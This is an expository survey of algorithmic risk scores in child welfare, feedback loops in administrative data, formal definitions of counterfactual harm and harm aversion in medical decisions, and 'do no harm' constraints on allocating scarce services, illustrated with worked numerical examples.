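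Staff who receive a score only as advice decide when to use it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing whether the state should intervene in a family. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and considered extreme ones. Disregarding mid-range scores is reasonable if they add little to what caseworkers already know about a family. It also means that making those scores slightly more accurate may not change decisions.

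*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. When supervisors saw a risk score beside the usual records, they placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the trial found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities. Referrals are reports to the agency, so the fall is good but indirect evidence that children were safer.

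### When decisions become data

Agencies record what their staff decide, and analysts use those records to build the next model. Suppose two districts have 1,000 families each, and 100 families in each have a serious problem. Because of old records, an agency visits a random 60% of families in the first district and a random 30% in the second. The visits uncover 60 problems in the first district and 30 in the second. A model fitted to these results rates the first district as twice as risky and recommends twice as many visits there. Those visits produce the same figures the next year, so the error persists even as the agency collects more data.

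Child-protection data carry this risk because many of the recorded outcomes are decisions. The score in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, predicts whether an agency will place a child in foster care. That decision reflects danger to the child, but also how caseworkers judged similar families in the past.

Even the information that staff enter may be unreliable. More than 30 American states adopted the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a structured form for rating families, and developers later turned it into more complex algorithms. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* compared the form's ratings with notes by the caseworkers who used it and found significant discrepancies in how the two described family risk.

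A new tool can also change the outcomes that later models learn from. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting predictive tools lowered confirmed cases of maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The fall was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children. It could mean that fewer children suffered harm or that investigators confirmed fewer of the cases they saw, and a later model trained on these records could not distinguish between the two.

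Successful help can lead a model to underestimate risk. If services keep a high-risk child safe, the child's file records worrying characteristics but no later harm. A model that doesn't account for the services will give the next similar child a lower score, and that child may not get the help that worked.

Gaming also distorts the data. Since 2018, American transplant records have included many balloon-pump patients who were less urgent than their status implied. A model trained on those records might give the pump less weight, which would hurt patients who need one. Anagnostides and colleagues note that developers often respond to such shifts by retraining repeatedly, and that under certain assumptions the model eventually stops changing. In the two invented districts, the model stops changing immediately but is still wrong about where the problems are.

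## Defining and measuring harm

A change that raises average welfare can still leave some people worse off, as Kube and colleagues' simulated reallocation of homelessness services did. Doctors' maxim for such cases is "first, do no harm", a duty that medical ethicists call *non-maleficence*. On a strict reading, this duty takes priority over the duty to help. But almost every useful treatment harms some patients, so anyone who builds the maxim into software has to define harm precisely and decide how much benefit justifies causing it.

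### Worse off than otherwise

The most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*. By this definition, an act harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) formalize this account mathematically and respond to its best-known difficulties.

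One difficulty is telling harm from a failure to help. Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. Bob would have been happier with them, so the account seems to imply that she harmed him, though most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by measuring harm against a stated *default* action or policy. Here the default is that Alice keeps her clubs. If she worked in a golf shop and Bob had already paid, the default would be to hand them over, and keeping them would harm him. Similarly, a doctor who ignores the guidelines and leaves a patient untreated harms the patient, while a passer-by who does nothing has only failed to help.

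Another difficulty is *pre-emption*. Suppose Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them anyway, so the account implies that Alice did him no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the question is about Alice's direct effect on Bob. They hold Eve's actual behaviour fixed, so she steals nothing, and ask what Bob would have had if Alice had stolen nothing either. He would have had his clubs, so Alice harmed him.

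Measuring harm while holding other people's behaviour fixed does not always give the right answer. In one case, Alice steals $1 of Bob's $2, which happens to stop Eve from stealing both dollars. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who cannot reach him, shoots him to spare him the pain. The two cases have the same causal structure, but people tend to say that Alice harmed Bob in the robbery and not in the shooting. Richens and colleagues therefore measure only the direct harm in the robbery, but in the shooting they measure the total harm, which includes the effect of Alice's action on what Eve does.

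Whoever applies the definition of harm must choose the default and causal path, much as a researcher must choose whether to compare a drug with a placebo or another drug. This makes the definition flexible, but it also means the formula cannot settle a disagreement about what people owe each other.

### Harm as the cause of a bad outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) instead defines harm through causation. As Richens and colleagues restate the definition, an act harms a person if the person ends up below a default, which is a level of welfare and not an action, and the act caused this outcome rather than a better one that another available act could have produced.

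The test for causation lets some facts stay as they actually were while the act changes. Eve's failure to steal can be one of those facts, so the test handles pre-emption without a separate decision about causal paths.

Richens and colleagues object that the test finds too much harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to attempt a rescue. One enemy sharpshooter will fire only if the officer tries, and another will fire only if he doesn't, so the soldier dies either way. But if the first sharpshooter's actual inaction stays fixed, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, although he could not have saved him.

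They also object to the numerical version in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), which compares each outcome with the best alternative. Under that version, a drug that never does worse than no drug can still count as harmful, because a different drug would have saved some of the patients who died. This standard is sensible for a doctor who knows exactly how each patient will respond, but less suitable for describing the dangers of a medicine, which researchers usually compare with a placebo.

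Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is whatever a doctor ought to do, the recommended treatment is compared with itself and so can never count as harmful, even if it unexpectedly kills the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that the default need not be the recommended action. It could be no treatment, and compared with that, the recommended treatment may do a great deal of harm.

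### Expected harm and harm aversion

Let U(a) be a person's welfare under action a, and U(d) the same person's welfare under the default. Richens and colleagues define the expected harm and benefit of the action as

h(a) = E[max(0, U(d) − U(a))]

b(a) = E[max(0, U(a) − U(d))]

where E means the average over everything that is uncertain. The maximum keeps losses and gains apart, so one patient's gain does not cancel another's loss. To judge an act afterwards, an investigator takes the same average over only those possibilities that fit what actually happened.

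Their first theorem connects these quantities to ordinary expected welfare:

E[U(a)] − E[U(d)] = b(a) − h(a)

In any single case, either the harm or the benefit is zero, and benefit minus harm equals U(a) − U(d). Averaging over all cases proves the theorem. A system that maximises expected welfare is therefore indifferent to an increase in harm if benefit increases by the same amount, because its objective does not change.

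To make a system avoid harm, Richens and colleagues replace welfare with a *harm-penalised utility*:

V(a) = U(a) − λh(a)

λ is the system's *harm aversion*. Maximising the average of V is the same as maximising b(a) − (1 + λ)h(a), so each unit of harm needs more than 1 + λ units of benefit to justify it. At λ = 0 the system is an ordinary welfare maximiser, and at λ = 1 each unit of harm needs more than two units of benefit.

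The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so total survival is 80%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction. Welfare is 1 for a patient who survives and 0 for one who dies, and the default is no treatment.

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
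|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Harm-penalised utility | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.1λ |

Treatment 1 harms nobody, because every patient who dies after it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 harms the allergic patients who would have recovered without it. The figure of 0.1 assumes that the allergy is equally common among patients who would and would not have recovered untreated, so half of the 20% of patients it kills would otherwise have lived.

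Treatment 1 is preferable for any positive λ. If only treatment 2 were available, a harm-averse system would still use it as long as λ was below 3.

When the two treatments have the same survival rate, it is easy to avoid harm. Suppose instead that chemists improve treatment 2 so that only 15% of patients are allergic to it. Its survival rate rises to 85% and its expected harm falls to 0.075. A system with λ above two-thirds would still choose treatment 1, and five more patients in every hundred would die than with treatment 2.

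Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. Richens and colleagues imagine an investor who expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 whatever the market does. A risk-averse assistant never chooses the trade, however risk-averse it is, because it does not distinguish market swings from losses it causes. A harm-averse assistant chooses the trade once λ, the strength of its harm aversion, exceeds about 12, and multiplies the investment by 20 below that.

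Giving the system a fixed penalty for each death after treatment 2 might be simpler, but the right penalty depends on how many of those patients would have lived without treatment, which can vary between populations. An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as well on average with less harm. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on circumstances, actions and actual outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions affect outcomes. The theorem does not show that such a change is likely.

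### What a trial cannot show

Suppose researchers randomly assign 3,000 patients in equal numbers to no treatment, treatment 1 or treatment 2. About 500 survive without treatment, and about 800 survive with each treatment. These results do not show whether one treatment harms more patients than the other. A larger trial would not help, because harm depends on how the same patient would fare with and without treatment, and each patient is in only one group.

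The trial does set limits on the harm. Let p be the survival rate with treatment, q the rate without it, and H the share of patients who die with treatment but would have lived without it. These patients are among those who die when treated, so H cannot exceed 1 − p. They are also among those who survive untreated, so H cannot exceed q. The share whom the treatment saves is H + p − q, which cannot be negative. Together these conditions give

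max(0, q − p) ≤ H ≤ min(q, 1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.5, H lies between 0 and 0.2. The next table gives three populations that would all produce the same trial results.

| Type of patient | No harm | Harm of 0.1 | Greatest possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survives either way | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Survives only with treatment | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Survives only without treatment | 0% | 10% | 20% |
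| Dies either way | 20% | 10% | 0% |

Post-mortem examinations would not narrow the range for treatment 2. They might prove that an allergic reaction killed all 200 patients who died, but they would not show how many of the 200 would have survived the disease untreated. Knowledge of how a treatment works can narrow the range. If pharmacologists are sure that treatment 1 cannot make any patient worse, its harm is zero, even if the trial's limits allow a higher figure.

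Estimates of harm from real trials rely on assumptions that the trial data cannot test. Richens and colleagues applied their formula for harm to a model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, fitted to data from randomised trials. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one would reduce expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on the model's assumption that a patient's individual characteristics and random variation carry over unchanged from one dose to another. The trials estimate average improvement at each dose, which is not enough to test that assumption.

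Information collected about patients before treatment can narrow the limits. *What's the Harm* (2022), by Nathan Kallus, derives the tightest limits that such information allows. Two invented examples illustrate this. In each, a feature divides the patients into equal halves, and overall survival is still 50% without treatment and 80% with it.

| Half of the patients | Survival untreated | Survival treated | Possible harm |
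|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 90% | 95% | 0 to 0.05 |
| Severe disease | 10% | 65% | 0 to 0.10 |
| Without a gene variant | 30% | 100% | 0 |
| With the gene variant | 70% | 60% | 0.10 to 0.40 |

Separating mild from severe disease lowers the maximum share of the whole population that treatment could harm from 20% to 7.5%. Separating patients by the gene variant leaves the maximum at 20% but proves that treating everyone harms at least 5% of patients. If doctors treat only the patients without the variant, survival rises to 85% and nobody is harmed.

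Kallus calculates upper and lower limits on the harm from two policies: giving everybody a new treatment, and giving each recognisable group whichever treatment has the better average outcome. These limits are meant to flag changes that may injure many people even though the average looks fine. When the outcome is survival or death, the lower limit under the second policy is always zero, because no group receives a treatment that lowers its survival rate. The data therefore cannot prove that the second policy harms anyone, although they can show that it harms few people.

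### Choosing a policy when the harm is uncertain

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2023), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, make the choice of policy itself depend on harm. They give a gain of G to each patient whom the treatment saves, a loss of L to each patient whom it kills, and a cost of c to every treatment. The utility is *asymmetric* when L and G differ, and a "do no harm" principle makes L larger. The average gain from treating is

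G(p − q) − (L − G)H − c

If L equals G, the middle term disappears and a trial gives a doctor all the information needed for the decision. If L is larger than G, the decision depends on H, which the trial leaves uncertain.

Setting c = 0, G = 1 and L = 1 + λ in the main example gives the harm-penalised utility, with an average gain of 0.3 − λH. Since H is at most 0.2, treatment is certain to be worthwhile when λ is below 1.5, but may not be when λ is higher.

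Ben-Michael and colleagues handle this uncertainty by choosing a policy to compare with and minimising the largest possible loss relative to it. They consider treating nobody, treating everybody, and following an *oracle*, an imaginary adviser who knows H. The answer depends on the comparison:

| Comparison policy | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | Treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
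| Treat everybody | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Follow the oracle | Treat | Treat | Do not treat |

When λ is 2, treating is 0.1 worse than not treating if H is 0.2, and 0.3 better if H is 0. Someone who measures losses against the oracle treats, because treating risks a regret of 0.1 and not treating risks 0.3, but someone who measures them against treating nobody withholds the treatment, because that guarantees no loss.

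Ben-Michael and colleagues found similar disagreement when they applied the method to right heart catheterisation, an invasive test for seriously ill patients. The recommended rules varied substantially with the weight given to harm and the comparison policy. A hospital would have to justify both choices and could not derive them from patient records.

### The case for using only estimable effects

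Some statisticians think decisions should not depend on H at all. *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2023) sets out an alternative called *interventionist harm*. A treatment harms a patient if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. By this definition, treating people who have the gene variant is harmful, but treatments 1 and 2 are not, because both raise survival from 50% to 80%.

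This definition fits part of medical practice. Sarvet and Stensrud note that Beauchamp and Childress, in their standard textbook of medical ethics, judge doctors who impose a risk by whether they took "due care". A doctor who prescribes a treatment that trials have found as good as the existing one has normally met that standard, even if the new treatment kills a few patients whom the old one would have saved.

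Sarvet and Stensrud say they promote neither approach, but they identify two serious drawbacks of the counterfactual one. When the outcome is death, a policy that gives extra weight to harm will in general lead to more deaths, as in the choice between treatment 1 and the improved treatment 2. Nobody can check such a policy directly either, because even after the outcome is known, a patient almost never learns whether the treatment changed it.

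Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and call the counterfactual approach "dangerously misguided". They discuss an example by the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a trial finds that 49% of men recover with a drug and 21% without it. Outside the trial, men choose for themselves:

| | Recover | Do not recover |
|---|---|---|
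| Take the drug | 49% | 21% |
| Decline the drug | 21% | 9% |

In this unusual case, combining the two sources gives the exact amount of harm. Men who choose the drug and recover make up 49% of all men, which equals the recovery rate when everyone in the trial takes it, so none of the men who would decline the drug would recover on it. By the same reasoning, none of the men who would choose it would recover without it. The drug therefore saves 49% of men and harms 21%.

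A doctor who insists on three patients saved for each one harmed would withhold the drug, because it saves only 49 for every 21 it harms. Recovery would then fall from 49% to 21%, which Dawid and Senn find hard to regard as ethical. Asking each man what he wants works better than either policy, giving a recovery rate of 70%. Dawid and Senn therefore recommend recording patients' intentions, because knowing them improves decisions without having to estimate harm.

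They also doubt that researchers can often combine data in this way, because it requires the men inside and outside the trial to be alike. In a large arthritis study with two nearly identical parts, patients who received lumiracoxib had different outcomes depending on which part they were in.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a further problem that arises with three or more options. Their invented example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis:

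| Treatment | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Death (1/6) | Latent tuberculosis (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (1/2) | Cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | Multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (5/6) | Cure without side effects (1/6) |

A hospital that changes its tuberculosis treatment whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms could end up with a treatment that is worse than none by the same test. The worst outcomes are, in order, death, extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis and latent infection. At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with none, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so the hospital could switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones. But at least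 two-thirds of patients would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics.

The cycle arises because the test counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses, so avoiding side effects counts as much as avoiding death. The harm-penalised utility is less vulnerable to this objection because it includes the size of each loss and, with a fixed default, gives every treatment a single number, so the ranking cannot form a cycle. But cycles may return if the default changes whenever a new treatment becomes standard.

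### The case for treating harm differently

Supporters of asymmetric utilities accept that their policies may let more people die, but they deny that the number of deaths is all that matters. The disease causes every death after treatment 1, while some deaths after treatment 2 are caused by what the doctor did. Many people think that killing is worse than letting die, and a utility function that depends only on who survives cannot represent this view.

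Sarvet and Stensrud question whether giving a treatment to someone it will kill is a different kind of error from withholding it from someone it would save. In both cases, the decision-maker fails to choose the option under which the patient lives. The first error seems worse only if treating counts as doing something and not treating doesn't. The asymmetry therefore depends on which option is the default, and it is strongest where people agree on what the default should be.

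Another criticism is that counterfactual utilities are irrational. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil illustrated this in 2025 with a game of Russian roulette in which a player must choose between a 1 in 6 and a 1 in 7 chance of death. They gave half as much credit for a life saved by the safer option as for one saved by the riskier option, and assumed that the two outcomes were independent. Under these assumptions, the 1 in 6 chance of death scores higher.

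Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the absurdity comes from the setting. They apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or impose cash bail. About 83% of those released would avoid rearrest, compared with 86% under bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people but causes one for 12%. A judge who thinks the state should be especially reluctant to cause harm might reasonably prefer release.

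They also prove that such preferences can be consistent. The usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty include *transitivity*, which forbids preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Counterfactual utilities satisfy these axioms if people rank complete descriptions of a situation, including what would have happened under each alternative. Violations can appear only when somebody looks at actual outcomes alone.

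This answers the charge of incoherence, but it does not show that judges or doctors should have these preferences. The bail example also depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If bail never caused a rearrest, it would prevent one for about 2.4% of people and harm nobody in this sense. The same utility function would then recommend bail, even though the two outcome rates would be unchanged. A judge who instead assigned a fixed disutility to detention would need only the outcome rates, and would favour release whenever that disutility exceeded the 2.4-point gain.

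An earlier theorem by Koch and Imai explains why this difficulty is hard to avoid. Trial data can always determine the average of a counterfactual utility only if the utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each possible outcome. With two options, any utility of that form leads to the same choices as an ordinary one, so a doctor choosing between treatment and no treatment cannot have a preference that is both truly counterfactual and always measurable from a trial. With three or more options, some preferences can be both.

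For the treatments in the main example, the two approaches lead to these choices:

| Choice | Using only estimable effects | Using harm-penalised utility |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 or treatment 2, both with 80% survival | No preference | Treatment 1 for any λ above 0 |
| Treatment 2 or no treatment | Treatment 2 | Treatment 2 if λ is below 3 |
| Treatment 1 or the improved treatment 2, with 85% survival | Improved treatment 2 | Treatment 1 if λ is above two-thirds |

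The last column assumes that the doctor knows how each drug works and how common the allergy is among patients who would have recovered untreated. From the trial results alone, the doctor could conclude only that the harm is between 0 and 0.2 for both treatments 1 and 2, so even a very harm-averse doctor would have no reason to choose one over the other.

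## Allocation under a "do no harm" rule

A *no-harm rule*, which bars a system from causing harm to achieve benefits or limits how much harm it may cause, is harder to apply to allocation than to treatment. A doctor who chooses between two drugs usually affects one patient, but an organisation with a fixed number of places can rarely help one person without refusing somebody else or taking back what somebody already has.

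### A hundred befriending places

Suppose a charity has 100 volunteers, each of whom visits one lonely person every week. The 100 people being visited each gain 1 point of wellbeing, and another 100 people on the waiting list would each gain 3. A system that maximises total welfare would reassign every volunteer to someone on the waiting list, because this would add 300 points and take away 100, for a net gain of 200.

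In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick called the strictest kind of rule a *side constraint*, which limits what someone may do in pursuit of a goal and is not itself a goal. Someone whose only goal was to minimise violations of rights would violate one right to prevent five similar violations, but someone bound by a side constraint would not. Nozick left open whether such constraints might give way to prevent a catastrophe. His constraints protect rights, so taking away someone's visitor would break a constraint only if that person had a right to the visits. An absolute no-harm rule is much wider because it forbids any loss of wellbeing.

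Three other rules are less strict. A cap allows harm up to a fixed total. A penalty, such as the harm-penalised utility of Richens and colleagues, subtracts λ points for each point of harm. Moving all the places is then worth 300 − 100 − 100λ points, which is positive only if λ is below 2. A group rule allows individual losses as long as no group loses on average.

For the group rule, suppose the charity works in two districts, each with half the current clients and half the waiting list. Suppose also that all the current clients are over 80 and everyone waiting is younger.

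| Rule, measured against the present allocation | Places moved | Gain in total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 200 |
| Absolute constraint | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 40 points of harm | 40 | 80 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Penalty with λ = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| No district worse off | 100 | 200 |
| No age group worse off | 0 | 0 |

The penalty moves either all the places or none, because every move has the same gain and loss. The group rule produces opposite results depending on how the charity divides people, so whoever chooses the groups strongly influences the allocation.

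### How the default decides who is harmed

All of these results treat the present allocation as the default. The next table gives the total harm from keeping the places as they are and from moving them, under five possible defaults.

| Default | Harm from keeping the places | Harm from moving them all |
|---|---|---|
| Present clients keep their visitors | 0 | 100 |
| Nobody has a visitor | 0 | 0 |
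| Those who would gain most have visitors | 300 | 0 |
| A lottery among all 200 people | 150 | 50 |
| Everyone has a visitor | 300 | 100 |

If the default is that nobody has a visitor, moving the places harms no one, and even an absolute rule allows it. If the default is that visitors go to those who would gain most, leaving the places as they are is the harmful choice. If the default is a lottery, an absolute rule forbids both moving the places and leaving them as they are, so the charity can only use the lottery.

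In the last row, refusing help counts as harm. Under scarcity, every award withholds help from someone, so an absolute rule forbids every allocation. It also forbids closing the scheme, which would cause 400 points of harm. A penalty doesn't change how the system ranks the options, whatever the value of λ, because nobody can do better than the default and so less harm always means more welfare.

The right default depends on whether the present clients have a claim to their visitors. They have some claim if they have come to rely on a particular volunteer's friendship. Losing it may even leave them worse off than if the visits had never begun. If each of them ended up half a point worse off than without any visits, the move would cause 50 points of harm even when the default is that nobody has a visitor. The people waiting could reply that the present clients merely applied first.

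A charity could respect existing friendships by reassigning a place only when it falls vacant, so that no present client loses a visitor. But if harm is measured against the present waiting-list rule, the next person in the queue loses a place whenever the new rule gives it to someone else. A charity that promises to harm nobody should therefore say whether it is protecting the present allocation or the present rule.

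A rule that protects the present allocation protects it no matter how it came about. The charity's clients, for example, might be friends of a former manager. In the American hospitals that ranked patients by predicted cost, choosing sicker Black patients over healthier white ones would have taken places from some white patients, so a strict rule with the old list as its default would have forbidden the correction.

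### Losses that a loneliness rule would miss

A "do no harm" rule can prevent only the harms that somebody measures. Suppose a council sets its software to reduce its clients' average loneliness and adds a rule that no client's loneliness score may rise. Rosa, who is 74 and has friends at a lunch club, gets a chatbot in place of her lift to the club. If her score falls, the swap satisfies both the objective and the rule, even though she has lost the people who would notice if she fell ill.

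The council could add a second rule that nobody's time with other people may fall. This would prevent the swap, but the system could still lower the score by using up unprotected goods, such as clients' sleep, privacy or patience with relatives. By the omitted-goods theorem, goods outside the measure lose out wherever they compete with it for the same budget. Protecting more goods leaves fewer exposed, but it can also lead the system to draw more heavily on the rest.

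Other losses are too small per person for a rule about individuals to catch. Suppose a plan gives 100 clients 1.5 points each and frees the resources by ending a weekly event where 1,000 residents meet their neighbours. Each resident loses 0.2 points. The plan adds 150 points and takes away 200, yet it passes a rule that nobody may lose more than half a point. A welfare maximiser that counted every resident would reject the plan, but this council scores only its clients.

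Surveying the residents might not reveal the loss. If individual changes vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average change in a sample of 100 people has a standard error of 0.2, which is as large as the loss. If the council resets the default after every decision, the same residents could lose 2 points each over ten such plans without any plan breaking the rule.

Individually harmless decisions can also add up to the loss of a common good. Suppose the lunch club has 30 members and needs 20 to pay for its hall. The software offers one member after another a visitor at lunchtime, and each person who accepts becomes less lonely but leaves the club. The club survives the first ten departures and closes after the eleventh. Judged separately, ten of the decisions harm nobody and one harms the 19 remaining members, although all eleven contributed equally to the closure. To detect the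 harm they cause together, the council would have to compare the whole programme with a default in which it made none of the offers. That comparison would still have missed the harm in the invented city that separated its newcomers, because the city's loneliness scores did not measure the loss of mixing.

### Holding everything else fixed

One response is to protect every omitted good, whether or not anybody has listed it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this would work in their model. Let J be the goods in the proxy, K the omitted goods, and s⁰ the starting state. The designers set the proxy to

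Ũ(s_J) = U(s_J, s⁰_K)

The proxy equals the true value of a state when the omitted goods stay at their starting levels. If the system keeps them there, this holds in every state it can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true value. In the earlier example of a recommender system, optimisation would end at a true value of 19.7 instead of 14.1.

The result covers objectives that leave out factors, but not objectives that weight them wrongly, so a council that gives long tenancies too much weight relative to low rents could still do harm.

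It is harder to hold fixed a large set of things that nobody has identified. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that early research tried to limit a system's effect on the whole state of the world, and they expect this to remain difficult to do reliably. Almost any useful action changes something. A befriending visit changes a client's phone bill, her sleep and how often her daughter calls, and the rule would forbid even the changes that are improvements. The world also changes by itself. If a bus route closes, the software needs a default to decide whether to make up for the lost contact or only avoid adding to the loss.

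Holding goods fixed also limits the gain to what the proxy can deliver. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore combine it with human updates. At each round, people choose a proxy with just two goods, the ones with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the system trades one for the other while keeping the rest constant. Suppose the recommender's four goods start at 8, 4, 4 and 2, so that their squares use up the whole budget of 100:

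| After round | Levels of the four goods | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 4, 4, 2 | 18.0 |
| 1 | 5.83, 4, 4, 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 5, 5, 4, 5.83 | 19.8 |
| 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20.0 |

This process provably converges to the best feasible state when no good has increasing returns. But at every round, the people in charge must know how much each good matters, including goods left out of the original proxy because they were hard to measure.

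### Constraints with a stated level of confidence

A constraint on known harms can be much more practical. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) ask the designers of a learning algorithm to guarantee that it will rarely return a solution its users consider unacceptable. If D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm learns from D, and g measures the unwanted behaviour, the algorithm must satisfy

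Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Users choose g and the permitted risk δ. They do not need to know in advance which solutions are safe. The algorithm works in three steps:

1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. It uses the second part to test the candidate. If the data do not give enough confidence that the candidate is safe, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

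Testing on separate data matters because a candidate may look safest on the first part by luck. Thomas and colleagues tried the method on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The new algorithms kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

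They also used a detailed simulation of type 1 diabetes, in which software adjusts how much insulin a person injects before meals. A standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. In this experiment the default was the person's existing treatment, which the software kept unless the data supported a change.

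The δ in the formula limits the chance that the algorithm adopts an unsafe policy, but it does not limit the share of people whom the policy harms, because g is usually an average. A charity could apply the constraint to each group of clients separately, but it is hard to satisfy for small groups. Suppose a group averages 6.0 on the 3-to-9 UCLA loneliness scale, and the charity wants 95% confidence that a new policy will not raise the average. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, a test on n people needs a margin of 6 × √(ln 20 ÷ 2n). With 500 people the margin is 0.33, so the policy passes if their average is 5.67 or lower. With 50 people the margin is 1.04, so the average must be 4.96 or lower. A policy that would help a small group may therefore fail the test for lack of data, leaving the group with the old policy.

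Thomas and colleagues say that their method does not address harms the user never considered. It makes a listed harm much easier to control, but it does not protect Rosa's lunch club unless somebody includes the club in g.

### Who should change first under a cap

The cap in the befriending example assumed that the charity knew how much each person would lose. When only a range is known, a cautious planner can limit the harm in the worst case. Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026), in *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, start from a policy already in use and look for the change that

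maximises average welfare, subject to worst-case expected harm ≤ B

For outcomes that are either good or bad, the worst case is the upper end of the range that trial data allow. The planner then has a problem like packing a bag with a weight limit. Each possible change has a value, its average gain, and a weight, its worst-case harm. The best approach is to start with the changes that have the highest value for their weight, so the priority score is

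priority = average gain ÷ worst-case harm

Scauda and colleagues give an example with two groups of patients and three treatments. Treatment B is best for the first group and treatment C for the second. Each row of the table is based on an assumed 100 patients.

| Patients who could change | Good outcomes now | Good outcomes on the best treatment | Average gain | Worst-case harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
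| First group, on A | 15 | 65 | 50 | 15 | 3.3 |
| First group, on C | 20 | 65 | 45 | 20 | 2.3 |
| Second group, on A | 55 | 95 | 40 | 5 | 8.0 |
| Second group, on B | 65 | 95 | 30 | 5 | 6.0 |

Suppose the planner will accept at most 15 patients harmed in the worst case. Starting with the largest average gain would use up the whole allowance on the first row and produce 50 more good outcomes. If the planner followed the priority score instead, they would change the allocation for everyone in the second row and a third of the patients in the first, producing about 87 more good outcomes.

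Scauda and colleagues call the order *lexical* because the planner finishes one priority level before starting the next. Under certain conditions, the best change also involves what they call *leapfrogging*, in which patients go straight to the best treatment for their group, never to one that is merely better than their present treatment. Leapfrogging always occurs when outcomes are either good or bad and the planner assumes nothing about how an individual's outcomes under different treatments are related. With more than two outcomes, their main theorem also requires the best treatment to offer at least as high a chance as any other of reaching each level of welfare.

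When this condition fails, an intermediate service can be a better choice than the one with the best average. Suppose the present service gives 2 points of welfare to 30% of clients and nothing to the rest, a steady alternative gives everyone 1 point, and the service with the best average gives 2 points to 60% and nothing to the rest. If worst-case harm is capped at an average of 0.3 points per client, the planner could move everyone to the steady service, for an average welfare of 1.0. Moving people straight to the service with the best average would reach the cap after half of them had moved, for an average of only 0.9. The direct move uses up the cap faster because it might take both points from the people who are doing well now, while the steady service would take only one.

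Scauda and colleagues applied the scores to 987 patients in a breast cancer trial with ten treatment arms and four tumour types. The outcome was whether treatment had removed all signs of the cancer. The scores gave different priorities for dropping treatments than average gains did, especially when the researchers made no assumption about how outcomes were related. But the groups were small, and in simulations with the same group sizes, the method correctly identified only about half of the top three or top six priorities. The researchers present the analysis as an illustration, not clinical advice.

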